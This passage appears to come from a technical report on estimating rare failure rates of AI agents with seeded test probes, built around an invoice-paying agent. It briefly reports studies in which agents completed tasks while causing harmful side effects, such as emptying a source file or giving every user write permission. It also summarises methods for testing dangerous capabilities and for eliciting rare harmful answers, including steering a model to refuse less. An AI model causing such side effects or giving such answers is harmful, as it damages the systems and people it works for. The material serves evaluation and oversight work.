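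In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) group a model's answers by the confidence the model reports, and people check a random sample from each group. The reported confidence doesn't need to be accurate, because it only determines the groups. For GPT-5.5 on 8,000 exam questions, checking 200 answers gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under ideal Neyman allocation. Most answers fell into one or two confidence groups, so equal allocation used many checks on small groups that hardly affected the total.

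When there is a pilot, Choi and colleagues add half a success and half a failure to each group's results so that the estimated variance can't be zero. If the pilots for all task types are the same size and have no failures, every type gets the same estimated variance, and Neyman allocation becomes proportional allocation. Shen and colleagues' prior has the same effect, by symmetry. When failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000, most pilots will have none, so both methods usually give the allocation the operator could have chosen without a pilot. Choi and colleagues also prove that proportional allocation gives the best error limit of a kind that holds for any failure rates, which agrees with the result for records without failures.

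These methods are more useful for failures common enough to appear in a pilot, such as judgment errors that occur in a few percent of tasks. Even then, Morikawa and colleagues warn that minimising the variance of an average can leave few labels for small groups that matter for safety, so they recommend a minimum number of labels per stratum. In the running example, the 300 payment probes serve as that minimum.

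### Tasks of several steps

Some harmful outcomes require several steps to fail in a row. A double payment, for example, may have to get past a comparison of invoice numbers, a match with the purchase order, a contract check and a final approval. The operator can probe each step separately, and the same fixed-count rule then bounds the chance that all of them fail.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* develops this for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether an AI agent could acquire resources on its own. The evaluator divides the dangerous task into milestones and starts the agent from a prepared state at each one. Because completing the task is the bad outcome, a clean record here means the agent never passed a milestone.

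The paper's example comes from tests that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each attempted a task with four milestones, making ten unguided runs at each milestone, and failed all 40. At the paper's 97.5% confidence level, ten failures at one milestone show only that its success rate is at most 31%. Multiplying the four ceilings gives a 0.9% ceiling on passing all four milestones in a row. The joint calculation gives a much lower figure, because 40 failures are not compatible with a 31% success rate at all four milestones at once.

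For a sum of rates, the worst case puts all the risk in one type. For a product, it spreads the risk evenly, because a single very low rate would make the whole product small. The worst case here is a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone, and the chance of passing all four in a row is then

0.088⁴ ≈ 1 in 16,600

A deployed agent may try many times, and the risk then depends on what it loses when it fails. The paper asks how many attempts the agent can make before the ceiling on its chance of completing the task exceeds 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt:

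- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the answer is 169 attempts by a formula, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation.
- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the answer is 10.

If a failure erases all progress on a four-milestone task, the agent needs four successes in a row, and the risk grows roughly as Bp⁴, where B is the number of attempts and p is the success rate at each milestone. If failures erase no progress, the agent needs any four successes, and the risk grows roughly as (Bp)⁴/24. The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. To certify that the chance of completing the task over a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 1,200 clean runs in the first case and about 16 million in the second.

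As success becomes rarer at every milestone, the plan that needs the fewest runs approaches an equal split among the milestones that still limit the agent's chance of finishing. If the agent can save its progress after the third of four milestones, for example, it will almost certainly get past the last one with enough attempts, so nearly all the runs should go to the first three. The evaluator can also skip scripted steps that always succeed. In one six-step example with three such steps, 63 clean runs on the other three are enough to certify a completion chance of at most 1% over 100 attempts.

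Multiplying the rates requires the strong assumption that the agent's chance at each milestone is no higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. This could easily be false for the invoice agent, because a duplicate unusual enough to get past the first check may also get past the other three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites an earlier bound that allows any dependence between the steps. Applied to 40 clean runs, it gives a ceiling of 9.2% for a single pass, about 1,500 times as high as 1 in 16,600. An operator who can't rule out a shared cause should therefore also run the forged invoice through the whole process.

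The prepared states may also differ from those the agent reaches by itself, or the agent may find a route that skips a milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

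## Aiming probes at the likeliest failures

Suppose 1% of the invoice agent's tasks involve a foreign currency, and the agent fails on 1% of those and never on anything else. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If the probes have the same mix of tasks as the traffic, the operator needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and only about 300 of those will involve a foreign currency. An operator who already suspects foreign currencies can get the same chance from 299 foreign-currency probes.

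But the suspicion may be wrong. If the agent's real weakness is handwritten invoices in the home currency, all 299 probes will pass and provide no evidence about the other 99% of the traffic. The guaranteed ceiling for unequal allocations doesn't help, because the agent could fail every time on a kind of task that has no probes.

### Importance sampling

An operator who also runs some probes on the other tasks can still estimate the overall failure rate by correcting for the uneven mix of probes, a method called importance sampling.

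1. Choose a mix of probes in which the suspect kind is more common than in real traffic.
2. Run the probes and grade them.
3. Give each failure a weight, which is the real share of its kind of task divided by that kind's share of the probes.
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of probes.

In symbols, with Xᵢ again 1 for a failure on probe i and 0 for a pass,

estimate of p = (1/n) × the sum of Xᵢ P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

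Here zᵢ is the task in probe i, P(zᵢ) is its probability in real traffic, and Q(zᵢ) is its probability in the probe mix. The estimate is right on average as long as every task the system can fail has a nonzero probability in the probe mix.

Suppose half of the 10,000 monthly probes involve a foreign currency. Each failure on one of these probes has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. About 50 of the 5,000 will fail, so the weights add up to 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000. The count of 50 typically varies by about 7 by chance, so the estimate is typically off by about 14%. Getting the same precision from probes in the same mix as the traffic would take about 500,000 runs.

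### When one failure dominates

Going further and aiming 99% of the probes at foreign currencies would leave only 100 for everything else. A failure on one of those 100 would have a weight of 0.99/0.01, or 99, and would count as much as 9,801 failures on foreign-currency probes.

Now suppose the agent also fails on 1 in 10,000 of the other tasks, so the true overall rate is about 2 in 10,000. In 99 months out of 100, none of the 100 other probes fails, and the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the remaining month, one of them fails, and the estimate jumps to about 100 in 10,000. The monthly estimates average out to the true rate over many months, but none of them is close to it.

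The usual error margin does not reveal this. In a typical month the operator sees about 99 failures, all with the same small weight, and calculates a standard error of about 10%. Choi and Glynn (2025) describe the general problem in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. With a badly chosen mix, the sample may contain plenty of failures with moderate weights and have a well-behaved variance without having reached the region where most real failures occur. According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), any check that depends on the accuracy of an importance-sampling estimate is unlikely to work.

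A more useful check here looks at the weights of all probes, including those that pass. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) uses two such diagnostics, the largest weight's share of the total and the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

This is about 102 of 10,000 probes for the 99% mix and about 5,100 for the even split. The operator can calculate both numbers before running any probes, since they chose the mix and know the traffic shares.

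Drawing some of the probes from the ordinary traffic mix, a method called defensive sampling, also limits the weights. If a tenth of the probes come from that mix, no weight can exceed 10. One unexpected failure in 10,000 probes then adds at most 10 in 10,000 to the estimate, instead of 99 in 10,000.

### Searching for failure-prone inputs

The foreign-currency example assumes that someone already suspects where the model fails. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to find the weak spots. (Five nines means 99.999% correct, or one failure in 100,000.) They took nine school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a public test set, and replaced the names and numbers with placeholders, which gave roughly 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested three fairly small language models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting,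 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

The failures were strangely specific. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of gpt-oss's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. In one of them, the model had to calculate 2/7 of 84, which is 24, and answered 12. In a problem about a recipe that mixes teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio, 86% of Qwen's failures came from versions in which the ratio's water term was 1. Qwen tended to convert the cup into teaspoons in those versions, which the problem didn't ask for.

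To find such values, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, an established technique for estimating the chance of rare events:

1. Start with every value of every placeholder equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, have the model answer them, and keep the ones it gets wrong.
3. For each placeholder, calculate each value's share of the failures, using weights to correct for the mix that produced the batch.
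4. Move the drawing probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. After ten rounds, blend in some of the original uniform mix as a defence against large weights, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

They measured the saving as the number of uniformly drawn problems needed for a given width of confidence interval, divided by the number that their method needed. These are some of the results with a defensive share of 10%:

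| Model | Problem | Estimated failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | fruit harvest | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math | fruit harvest | 0.31% | 17 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math | fish and remoras | 0.061% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | juggler | 0.034% | 4.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | popcorn | 2.6% | none |

The 156-fold saving is an outlier. Across all 52 combinations of model, problem and setting with that defensive share, the median saving was 2.8-fold, and only six combinations had a saving of more than tenfold. Aiming saved nothing where failures were spread over many values, as in the popcorn problem.

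The failure rates in the table are also for majority votes, not single answers. Each model answered a problem 16 or 24 times, and a failure meant the majority vote was wrong. Voting removes random slips and leaves systematic errors, which are easier to aim at. For Gemini on the harvest problem, the saving was a factor of 1.06 with 4 votes, 2.75 with 8 and 156 with 16. If an invoice agent handles each invoice only once, there is no vote to take, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective in that case.

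### What the estimate depends on

The search needs failures to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out nine model-problem pairs because they had seen no failures in about 100,000 versions. The lowest rate they estimated was 0.017%, which is 17 times the rate that five nines allows. So the method made it easier to measure failure rates of about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the paper doesn't show that it does so at the rate in its title.

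The reported savings are also probably higher than a new user would get. Kim and colleagues tried many batch sizes, discarded those whose 99% intervals contained the true rate in fewer than 98 of 100 repetitions, and reported the best of the rest. They could calculate the true rate from a cached pool of answers to every version. A new user wouldn't know the true rate, so they couldn't run this check.

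A bigger obstacle for seeded probes is finding the right weight for each one. In the arithmetic problems, every version has the same probability by construction, so P(z) is known exactly. Nobody knows the probability that a supplier will send one particular invoice. The operator can instead weight whole kinds of task, such as 1% for foreign currencies, but then the probes must be typical of their kind. If someone picks out the hardest foreign-currency invoices and gives them the weight of ordinary ones, the estimate will be too high.

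### Aiming at rare outputs

A language model can also give different answers to the same request, so a failure may be rare even among its answers to one request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

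To estimate these chances with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues changed the model's internal activations so that it refused less often. They sampled answers from this altered model and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a further improvement for the narrower task of identifying requests that a model will comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts.

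This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model through an interface usually lacks. The estimate also applies to only one wording of the request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting from near-failures

Ordinary grading records only a pass or a fail. If one query has a 1 in 100 million chance of a bad answer and another has a 1 in a million chance, both will almost certainly pass, even though the second is 100 times more likely to fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures that no test has produced yet. It calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability.

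Jones and colleagues base their forecast on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study extremes such as floods and record temperatures. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of a few simple patterns. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the size of the deployment.

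The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same factor. In this made-up example the factor is 0.75:

| Queries | Typical highest elicitation probability | −log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 32,000 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2,400 | 3.4 |

A tester with 1,000 queries can observe the first two rows and forecast the other two.

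Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

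Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a program can calculate from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts were still good, but an operator who tried this with 1,000 invoice probes would need at least 100,000 runs. The method also wouldn't work if the agent always or never fails on a given invoice, because there would be no near-failures to extrapolate from.

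### Failure types missing from the test

The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were about 1,000 times as large as the test, and the test queries always came from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Even when the distributions match, a small test can miss a whole kind of task. Suppose 1 in 10,000 queries belongs to a kind that often causes failures. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted through them doesn't account for failures from the rare kind.

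Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, split the forecast error into several terms. One comes from fitting a line to only a few scores. With the settings that Jones and colleagues used, this term makes forecasts too high on average, which is the safer direction. A missing kind of failure adds another term, which can only lower the forecast and can outweigh the first.

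They also used real chatbot prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic to forecast how likely eleven pretrained models were to start a reply with a word from a list of offensive words. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at one or more deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, and larger models were not consistently better or worse. The test sets were smaller than those of Jones and colleagues, and picking the worst size makes the errors look larger. The experiment also doesn't establish that missing kinds of prompt caused the errors. On four of five other measures from WildChat, such as reply length, forecasts from 5,000 conversations were too high on average.

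An operator can't rule out the problem by checking that the test resembles the traffic overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two distributions can be almost identical by two standard measures while their extreme scores differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

Their own remedy is to train the model until its failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. In a version without safeguards, the forecast improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. In the first runs on the WildChat prompts, the forecasts also improved, but the models had stopped giving usable replies and wrote mostly asterisks.

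### Finding failures and bounding a rate

Importance sampling and forecasting both estimate a failure rate from something other than a plain count, and both can miss a weakness that nobody thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that an aimed mix of probes has to cover every region where failures occur, and that building one generally requires the information the test was meant to provide. Jones and colleagues raise a similar worry about searching for failures directly, since a search can turn up cases too rare to matter in practice and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

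It therefore seems best to keep two sets of probes. With 10,000 probes a month, the operator could draw 9,000 to match the traffic mix and aim 1,000 at whatever looks most likely to fail. If the 9,000 reveal no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.3 in 10,000 instead of 3.0, but the chance of catching the foreign-currency failure in a given month rises from 63% to more than 99.99%.

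As with any uneven split, the operator shouldn't pool the two sets without weights. About 10 of the 1,000 aimed probes would fail here, making the unweighted pooled rate about eleven times the true rate.

When an aimed probe fails, the next step is to find out how common its trigger is in real work, which often takes no further probes. The company's records show what share of invoices involve a foreign currency, and the operator can multiply that share by the failure rate on the aimed probes to estimate how much this weakness adds to the overall failure rate.

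## Setting the probe rate against its cost

At $2 per probe, the 10,000 monthly probes in the running example cost $20,000. More probes find faults sooner and support lower ceilings on the failure rate, so the operator has to weigh their price against the harm they prevent.

### What one probe costs

The cost of a probe includes building and checking it, running it, grading it, delaying real work, cleaning up its side effects, and replacing it once the system has seen it. Most published prices come from offline tests, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of delays and cleanup.

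Tasks are expensive when experts build them. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in the industry that makes practice tasks for training AI agents. Several put the price of a task with its grader at $200 to $2,000, and at $20,000 in rare cases. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. A seeded probe doesn't need a replica, because it runs in the real system.

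Language models build tasks for much less, but most of those tasks are unusable. In *EnactToM* (2026), a test of whether agents keep track of what others know, each generated task cost $0.74, but each accepted task cost $9.70 because only about one in 13 attempts was accepted. For *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept 150 of 1,046 candidate tasks for coding agents, at $8.16 per kept task. Running agents on the candidates accounted for 70% of that cost.

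Checking a task can cost more than building it automatically. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of realistic desktop tasks, two people each completed every task. The median task takes a person 1.6 hours, so two checks cost about $64 at $20 an hour. Several AI agents then attempted each task to expose gaps in its scoring. When experts redid 96 professional tasks from scratch for *APEX-Agents* (2026), they found a minor problem in 10% of them. An AI auditor is far cheaper, at about $0.60 per task in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), but it doesn't show that a person can complete the task.

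The price of a run depends mostly on the task's length and the model. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 each. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours per task and paid an average of $48.41 per task, ranging from $3.71 to $397.16 depending on the model.

Grading is nearly free when a program can compare the result with a known answer. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, estimated what several projects had paid to label errors in one record of an agent system's work:

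- about $38 for a team of five people
- about $9.20 for three experts
- about $1.80 for an AI judge, before any human checks
- almost nothing when the software generates the answer together with the task

Probes delay real tasks when the two share a queue. In the textbook model of a queue with one server and random arrivals, 1% more tasks lengthen the average wait by 2% if the server is busy half the time, but by 11% if it is busy 90% of the time. An operator can often avoid this delay by running more copies of the agent, but adding human reviewers is harder. If the agent correctly flags 10,000 forged probe invoices a month and a person spends a minute on each flag, the probes take up 167 hours of work a month. The operator therefore needs software that intercepts these flags before they reach a reviewer.

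An agent can complete a task and still cause harmful side effects. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to merge two files with a script that wouldn't add the same content twice, and it did so by emptying the source file. Other agents gave every user permission to change files. Four leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, and in 58% of all attempts they completed the task but caused the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues selected tasks that provoke such harm, so ordinary probes should cause less of it. However, they ran every task in an isolated container, whereas a probe in live work can damage real files. A forged invoice also leaves entries in the accounts that someone has to reverse.

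Probes also become less useful over time. Ma and colleagues worry that published tasks leak into training data and models memorise the answers. To avoid this, they assemble new tasks from interchangeable parts, which allows about 10³⁷ combinations. Clinics that hire actors to pose as patients have a similar problem. According to *Unannounced standardized patients*, a visit costs about $100 once the actors are trained. But actors who return to a clinic may find their way around more easily, so the programme may have to train new ones.

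Large programmes can spread their set-up costs over more probes. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews* gives costs of $60 to $150 per visit for a project in India with about 8,000 visits, and $900 to $1,000 for one in South Africa with about 400. Differences between the countries and projects probably explain part of this gap.

### How often to reuse a template

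An operator can spread the cost of a template over many probes, but probes from the same template tend to fail together. Suppose a template costs B to build and check, each use costs a further c₁, and the operator uses it m times. With an intra-class correlation of ρ, the cost per effective probe is

(B/m + c₁) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

which is lowest at

m = √(B(1 − ρ)/(c₁ρ))

With ρ = 0.1 and c₁ = $2, the operator should use a $200 template about 30 times, at a cost of about $34 per effective probe. A $10 template should be used about seven times, at $5.50 per effective probe. Cheaper templates save money directly and also by letting the operator use a greater variety of them.

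### A number of probes, not a share of traffic

A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate takes about 30,000 probes without a failure, whatever the traffic. At $2 each they cost $60,000, which is trivial for a large deployment and prohibitive for a small one:

| Real tasks in the period | Probe share needed | Probe cost per real task |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30% | 60 cents |
| 1 million | 3% | 6 cents |
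| 100 million | 0.03% | 0.06 cents |

A rule such as "probe 1% of traffic" would give the smallest of these deployments 1,000 probes and a ceiling of 3 in 1,000. It would give the largest a million probes, 33 times as many as it needs for this ceiling. (A ceiling on the number of real failures is different, since after a clean record it depends only on the probe share.)

The cost rises sharply if every customer wants a separate ceiling. Suppose the million monthly tasks come from 100 customers of equal size. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for each customer takes 3 million probes, or three per real task, and raises the cost per real task from 6 cents to $6. The operator could spread each customer's probes over several years, but only if the system stayed the same for that long. It is more realistic to pool the customers and argue that the agent treats them alike. That argument is weak for a customer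 with its own instructions or unusual invoices, who may need a separate set of probes and a higher ceiling.

### Real failures before the first failed probe

Besides helping to set an upper bound on the failure rate, probes can reveal that something has recently gone wrong. Suppose a supplier's new invoice format causes the agent to fail on a share q of real tasks and a share p of probes. How many real failures occur before a probe fails?

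1. On average, the first failed probe comes after 1/p probes.
2. With r probes per real task, the agent handles 1/(rp) real tasks in that time.
3. A share q of those tasks fail, which makes q/(rp) real failures on average.

If p equals q, they cancel, and the average is 1/r. That is 100 real failures at a probe share of 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. The fault's own failure rate affects only how long they take to accumulate. At a 1% share and a million tasks a month:

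| Failure rate caused by the fault | Real tasks before the first failed probe | Time | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 7 hours | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 1 month | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | over 8 years | 100 |

At a 1% share, there is one probe for every 100 real tasks. Both fail at the same rate, so on average about 100 real failures occur for each failed probe. This number varies widely. It is below 70 half the time and above 300 about one time in 20.

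If the probes are easier than real work and fail half as often, the average doubles to 200 real failures. A grader that catches only half of the failed probes has the same effect. Well-aimed probes lower the average. In the earlier foreign-currency example, aiming half the probes at foreign currencies cuts it from 100 to 2.

The result also assumes that one failed probe is enough to recognise the fault. That is reasonable if the agent almost never failed before, or if an engineer can tell that this is a new kind of failure. The assumption doesn't hold when an existing failure rate rises. The CUSUM chart with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year takes 14,500 probes on average to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 1 in 1,000. At a probe share of 1%, the doubling causes 1,450 additional failures on real tasks in that time.

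### The cheapest probe share

With the 1/r result, the operator can put a price on both too few probes and too many. Let c be the full cost of a probe, H the harm from one real failure, and ν the rate at which new faults arise, per real task. Probes cost cr per real task. Each fault causes 1/r real failures on average before a probe reveals it, and so costs H/r. The total cost per real task is

cr + νH/r

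The first term grows with r and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative c − νH/r² to zero gives the cheapest share:

r = √(νH/c)

At this share the operator spends as much on probes as it loses through failures, and the total is 2√(νHc) per task.

Suppose a probe costs $2, enough for an average run on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* plus a few cents for a program to forge the invoice. Suppose also that a real failure costs $500 and that one new fault arises per million tasks, which is one a month in the running example. The cheapest share of probes is then √0.00025, or about 1.6%, which is within the 1–4% range used in airports.

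| Probe share | Probes per month | Losses from failures per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $500,000 | $502,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 1.6% | $31,600 | $31,600 | $63,200 |
| 3% | $60,000 | $16,700 | $76,700 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $5,000 | $205,000 |

The total cost changes slowly near its minimum. Choosing half or twice the cheapest share costs only 25% more. Because the cheapest share depends on a square root, misjudging c, H or ν by a factor of four changes it only by a factor of two, so rough guesses are good enough. An operator who wants a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 every month needs a 3% share, which costs about 21% more than the minimum here.

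If a team of five people grades each probe, at $38 per probe, c rises to $40 and the cheapest share falls to 0.35%. Each fault then causes about 283 real failures instead of 63, and the monthly total rises to $283,000.

The fault rate ν is the hardest of the three to estimate. Faults can arise when a provider changes a model without telling its customers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 model services every hour and found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 service-years, or 0.86 per service per year. No provider they contacted confirmed a particular change. If each change introduced one fault, ν would be about 1 in 14 million tasks in the running example, and the cheapest share would be 0.4%. The operator's own changes and new invoice formats would increase ν.

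Faults of this kind arrive by the calendar, so a small deployment has more of them per task. With F faults a year and N real tasks a year, ν is F/N, and the cheapest number of probes per year is

rN = √(FHN/c)

With F = 0.86, a deployment with 12 million tasks a year should run about 51,000 probes. A deployment with a hundredth of that traffic, 120,000 tasks a year, should run about a tenth as many probes, or 5,100.

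Detecting that a model has changed is much cheaper than detecting a new fault. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the letter "x" and track the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its reply. Hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a method based on 100 algebra questions. But fewer than a quarter of the services that responded to them reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output and costs $0.52 a year for hourly checks. It uses prompts for which the model is about equally likely to give different answers, because even a small change to the model tends to make one answer clearly more likely.

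The operator can use either method to decide when to run more probes, though neither measures a failure rate. After an alarm, the operator could run 3,000 probes in one day for $6,000, which would give a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1 task in 1,000. That day's probe share would be 9%, so about 11 real failures would occur, on average, before the first failed probe.

### Where the cost model fails

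The model overstates the value of probes when faults are very rare. At a probe share of 1.6%, a fault that affects one task in a million takes more than five years to find on average, and causes about 63 real failures in that time. If the operator replaces the agent after a year, the fault causes at most about 12 real failures, and the probes have only a 17% chance of finding it. The formula still counts all 63 failures as ones that more probes could help prevent.

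It also ignores failures that people notice by themselves. If someone notices and reports a share g of real failures, about 1/(r + g) occur before anyone discovers the fault, and the cheapest probe share becomes

r = √(νH/c) − g

In the worked example, the probe share and the fraction of real failures that people notice have to add up to 1.6%. If people notice one real failure in 200, the cheapest probe share falls to 1.1%. If they notice more than about one in 63, the cheapest share in the model is zero. Probes are therefore most valuable for failures that people rarely notice, such as a double payment that the supplier keeps without reporting it.

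A fault keeps causing failures after a probe finds it, until it is repaired. If a fault affects 1 task in 100 and the repair takes two days, another 667 real failures occur after the first failed probe, ten times as many as before it. These failures add to the total cost but don't change which probe share is cheapest, because extra probes can't shorten the repair. Being able to switch the agent off quickly would help far more than adding probes.

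Some harms are too large for this kind of calculation. If a real failure costs $50,000, the cheapest probe share is 16%, and about six real failures still occur on average before a probe reveals the fault. Even with one probe for every real task, one real failure occurs on average. If a single failure could ruin the company or kill someone, the operator needs a safeguard that blocks the harmful action before it happens, because probes would usually find the fault too late.

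### Control items for crowd workers

A square root also appears in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, where Liu and colleagues asked how many control items to give people who estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker answers ℓ items, of which k are controls and ℓ − k are target items, whose values the organiser wants to learn. More controls give a better estimate of how far off a worker tends to be, but leave fewer answers for the target items.

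In their simplest model, a worker's answer is the true value plus a personal bias and random noise. The two-stage method estimates each worker's bias from the controls, subtracts it from that worker's other answers, and averages the corrected answers for each target item. The mean squared error is proportional to

(1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k)

This is lowest when k is about √ℓ. For 100 items, the exact optimum is 9 controls. The first few controls remove most of the uncertainty about the bias, and after that another answer to a target item is more useful than another control. If workers also differ in how noisy their answers are, the best number of controls rises to about √(3ℓ).

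The joint method estimates the biases and the target values together, so it also learns about workers by comparing their answers on the target items with those of other workers. With ℓ answers per worker, t target items and as many workers as target items, it needs about ℓ/√t controls. For 50 answers per worker and 400 target items, that is two or three controls, compared with about seven for the two-stage method. But the joint method depends more on having the right model. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers and analysed the answers as if there were no bias, the joint method needed almost half of all items as controls and still had a larger error than the two-stage method.

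They tested the rules on two sets of real answers. In one, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items. In the other, 386 people forecast the point differences in 245 American football games, with bookmakers' point spreads as the correct answers. They repeatedly divided the items at random into controls and targets and measured the error for different values of k. For football, the predicted numbers of controls were close to the best ones. For prices, the best numbers were somewhat higher, but using the predicted ones barely increased the error.

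This rule doesn't suit rare failures. For an agent that handles a million tasks, √ℓ gives 1,000 probes. If all 1,000 passed, the ceiling on the failure rate would be 3 in 1,000. If a new fault appeared, it would cause about 1,000 real failures on average before a probe caught it. In the worked example, the cost model gives nearly 16 times as many probes. Liu and colleagues wanted accurate average answers, and they could learn about a worker's bias from every control item. A worker's disastrous mistake once in 10,000 items would hardly affect their error measure and would rarely fall on a control item.

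## How failures on probes relate to failures on real tasks

If the invoice agent gets all 10,000 of a month's probes right, the operator can claim at 95% confidence that the probe failure rate p is below 3 in 10,000. But the company loses money on real invoices, so what it needs to know is the real failure rate q. Using the ceiling on p as a ceiling on q requires the transport assumption, that what holds on probes also holds on real tasks. The assumption can fail in three ways:

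- The mix of tasks differs. For example, credit notes may make up 2% of the real work but only 1% of the probes.
- Some real tasks resemble no probe. If nobody thought of handwritten invoices, no probe contains one.
- The test environment differs from the real one. The purchase-order system may time out now and then in live work, while the probes use a copy that always answers.

Engineers who test safety software have the same problem. Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that the safety standard IEC 61508 sets for claims based on failure-free tests. The first is that the tests have the same distribution as real demands. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* points out that if this condition holds and the grading is perfect, the only remaining doubt is about the amount of evidence, and more tests can reduce that doubt.

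### A bound that allows for a different mix

Suppose the operator sorts all tasks into types. As before, wᵢ is the share of real tasks that belong to type i, and pᵢ is the failure rate on probes of that type. Let vᵢ be the type's share of the probes, and ε the share of real tasks whose type has no probes at all. Among the types that do have probes, let ρ be the largest ratio wᵢ/vᵢ. (This ρ has nothing to do with the intra-class correlation, which usually has the same letter.)

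Assume for now that within each type the agent fails equally often on probes and on real tasks. The bound then takes three steps:

1. The real failure rate q is the sum of wᵢpᵢ over the types with probes, plus whatever the remaining tasks contribute.
2. Each wᵢ is at most ρvᵢ, so the sum is at most ρ times the sum of vᵢpᵢ. The sum of vᵢpᵢ is the probe failure rate p.
3. In the worst case, the agent fails on every task that has no matching probe, which adds ε.

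Together these give

q ≤ ρp + ε

In the credit-note example, ρ is 0.02/0.01 = 2. If handwritten invoices are 0.1% of the traffic, ε is 0.001. After 10,000 probes without a failure, the upper bound on q is 2 × 0.0003 + 0.001 = 0.0016, or 16 in 10,000. That allows up to 1,600 real failures a month, compared with 300 if the operator assumes that q equals p.

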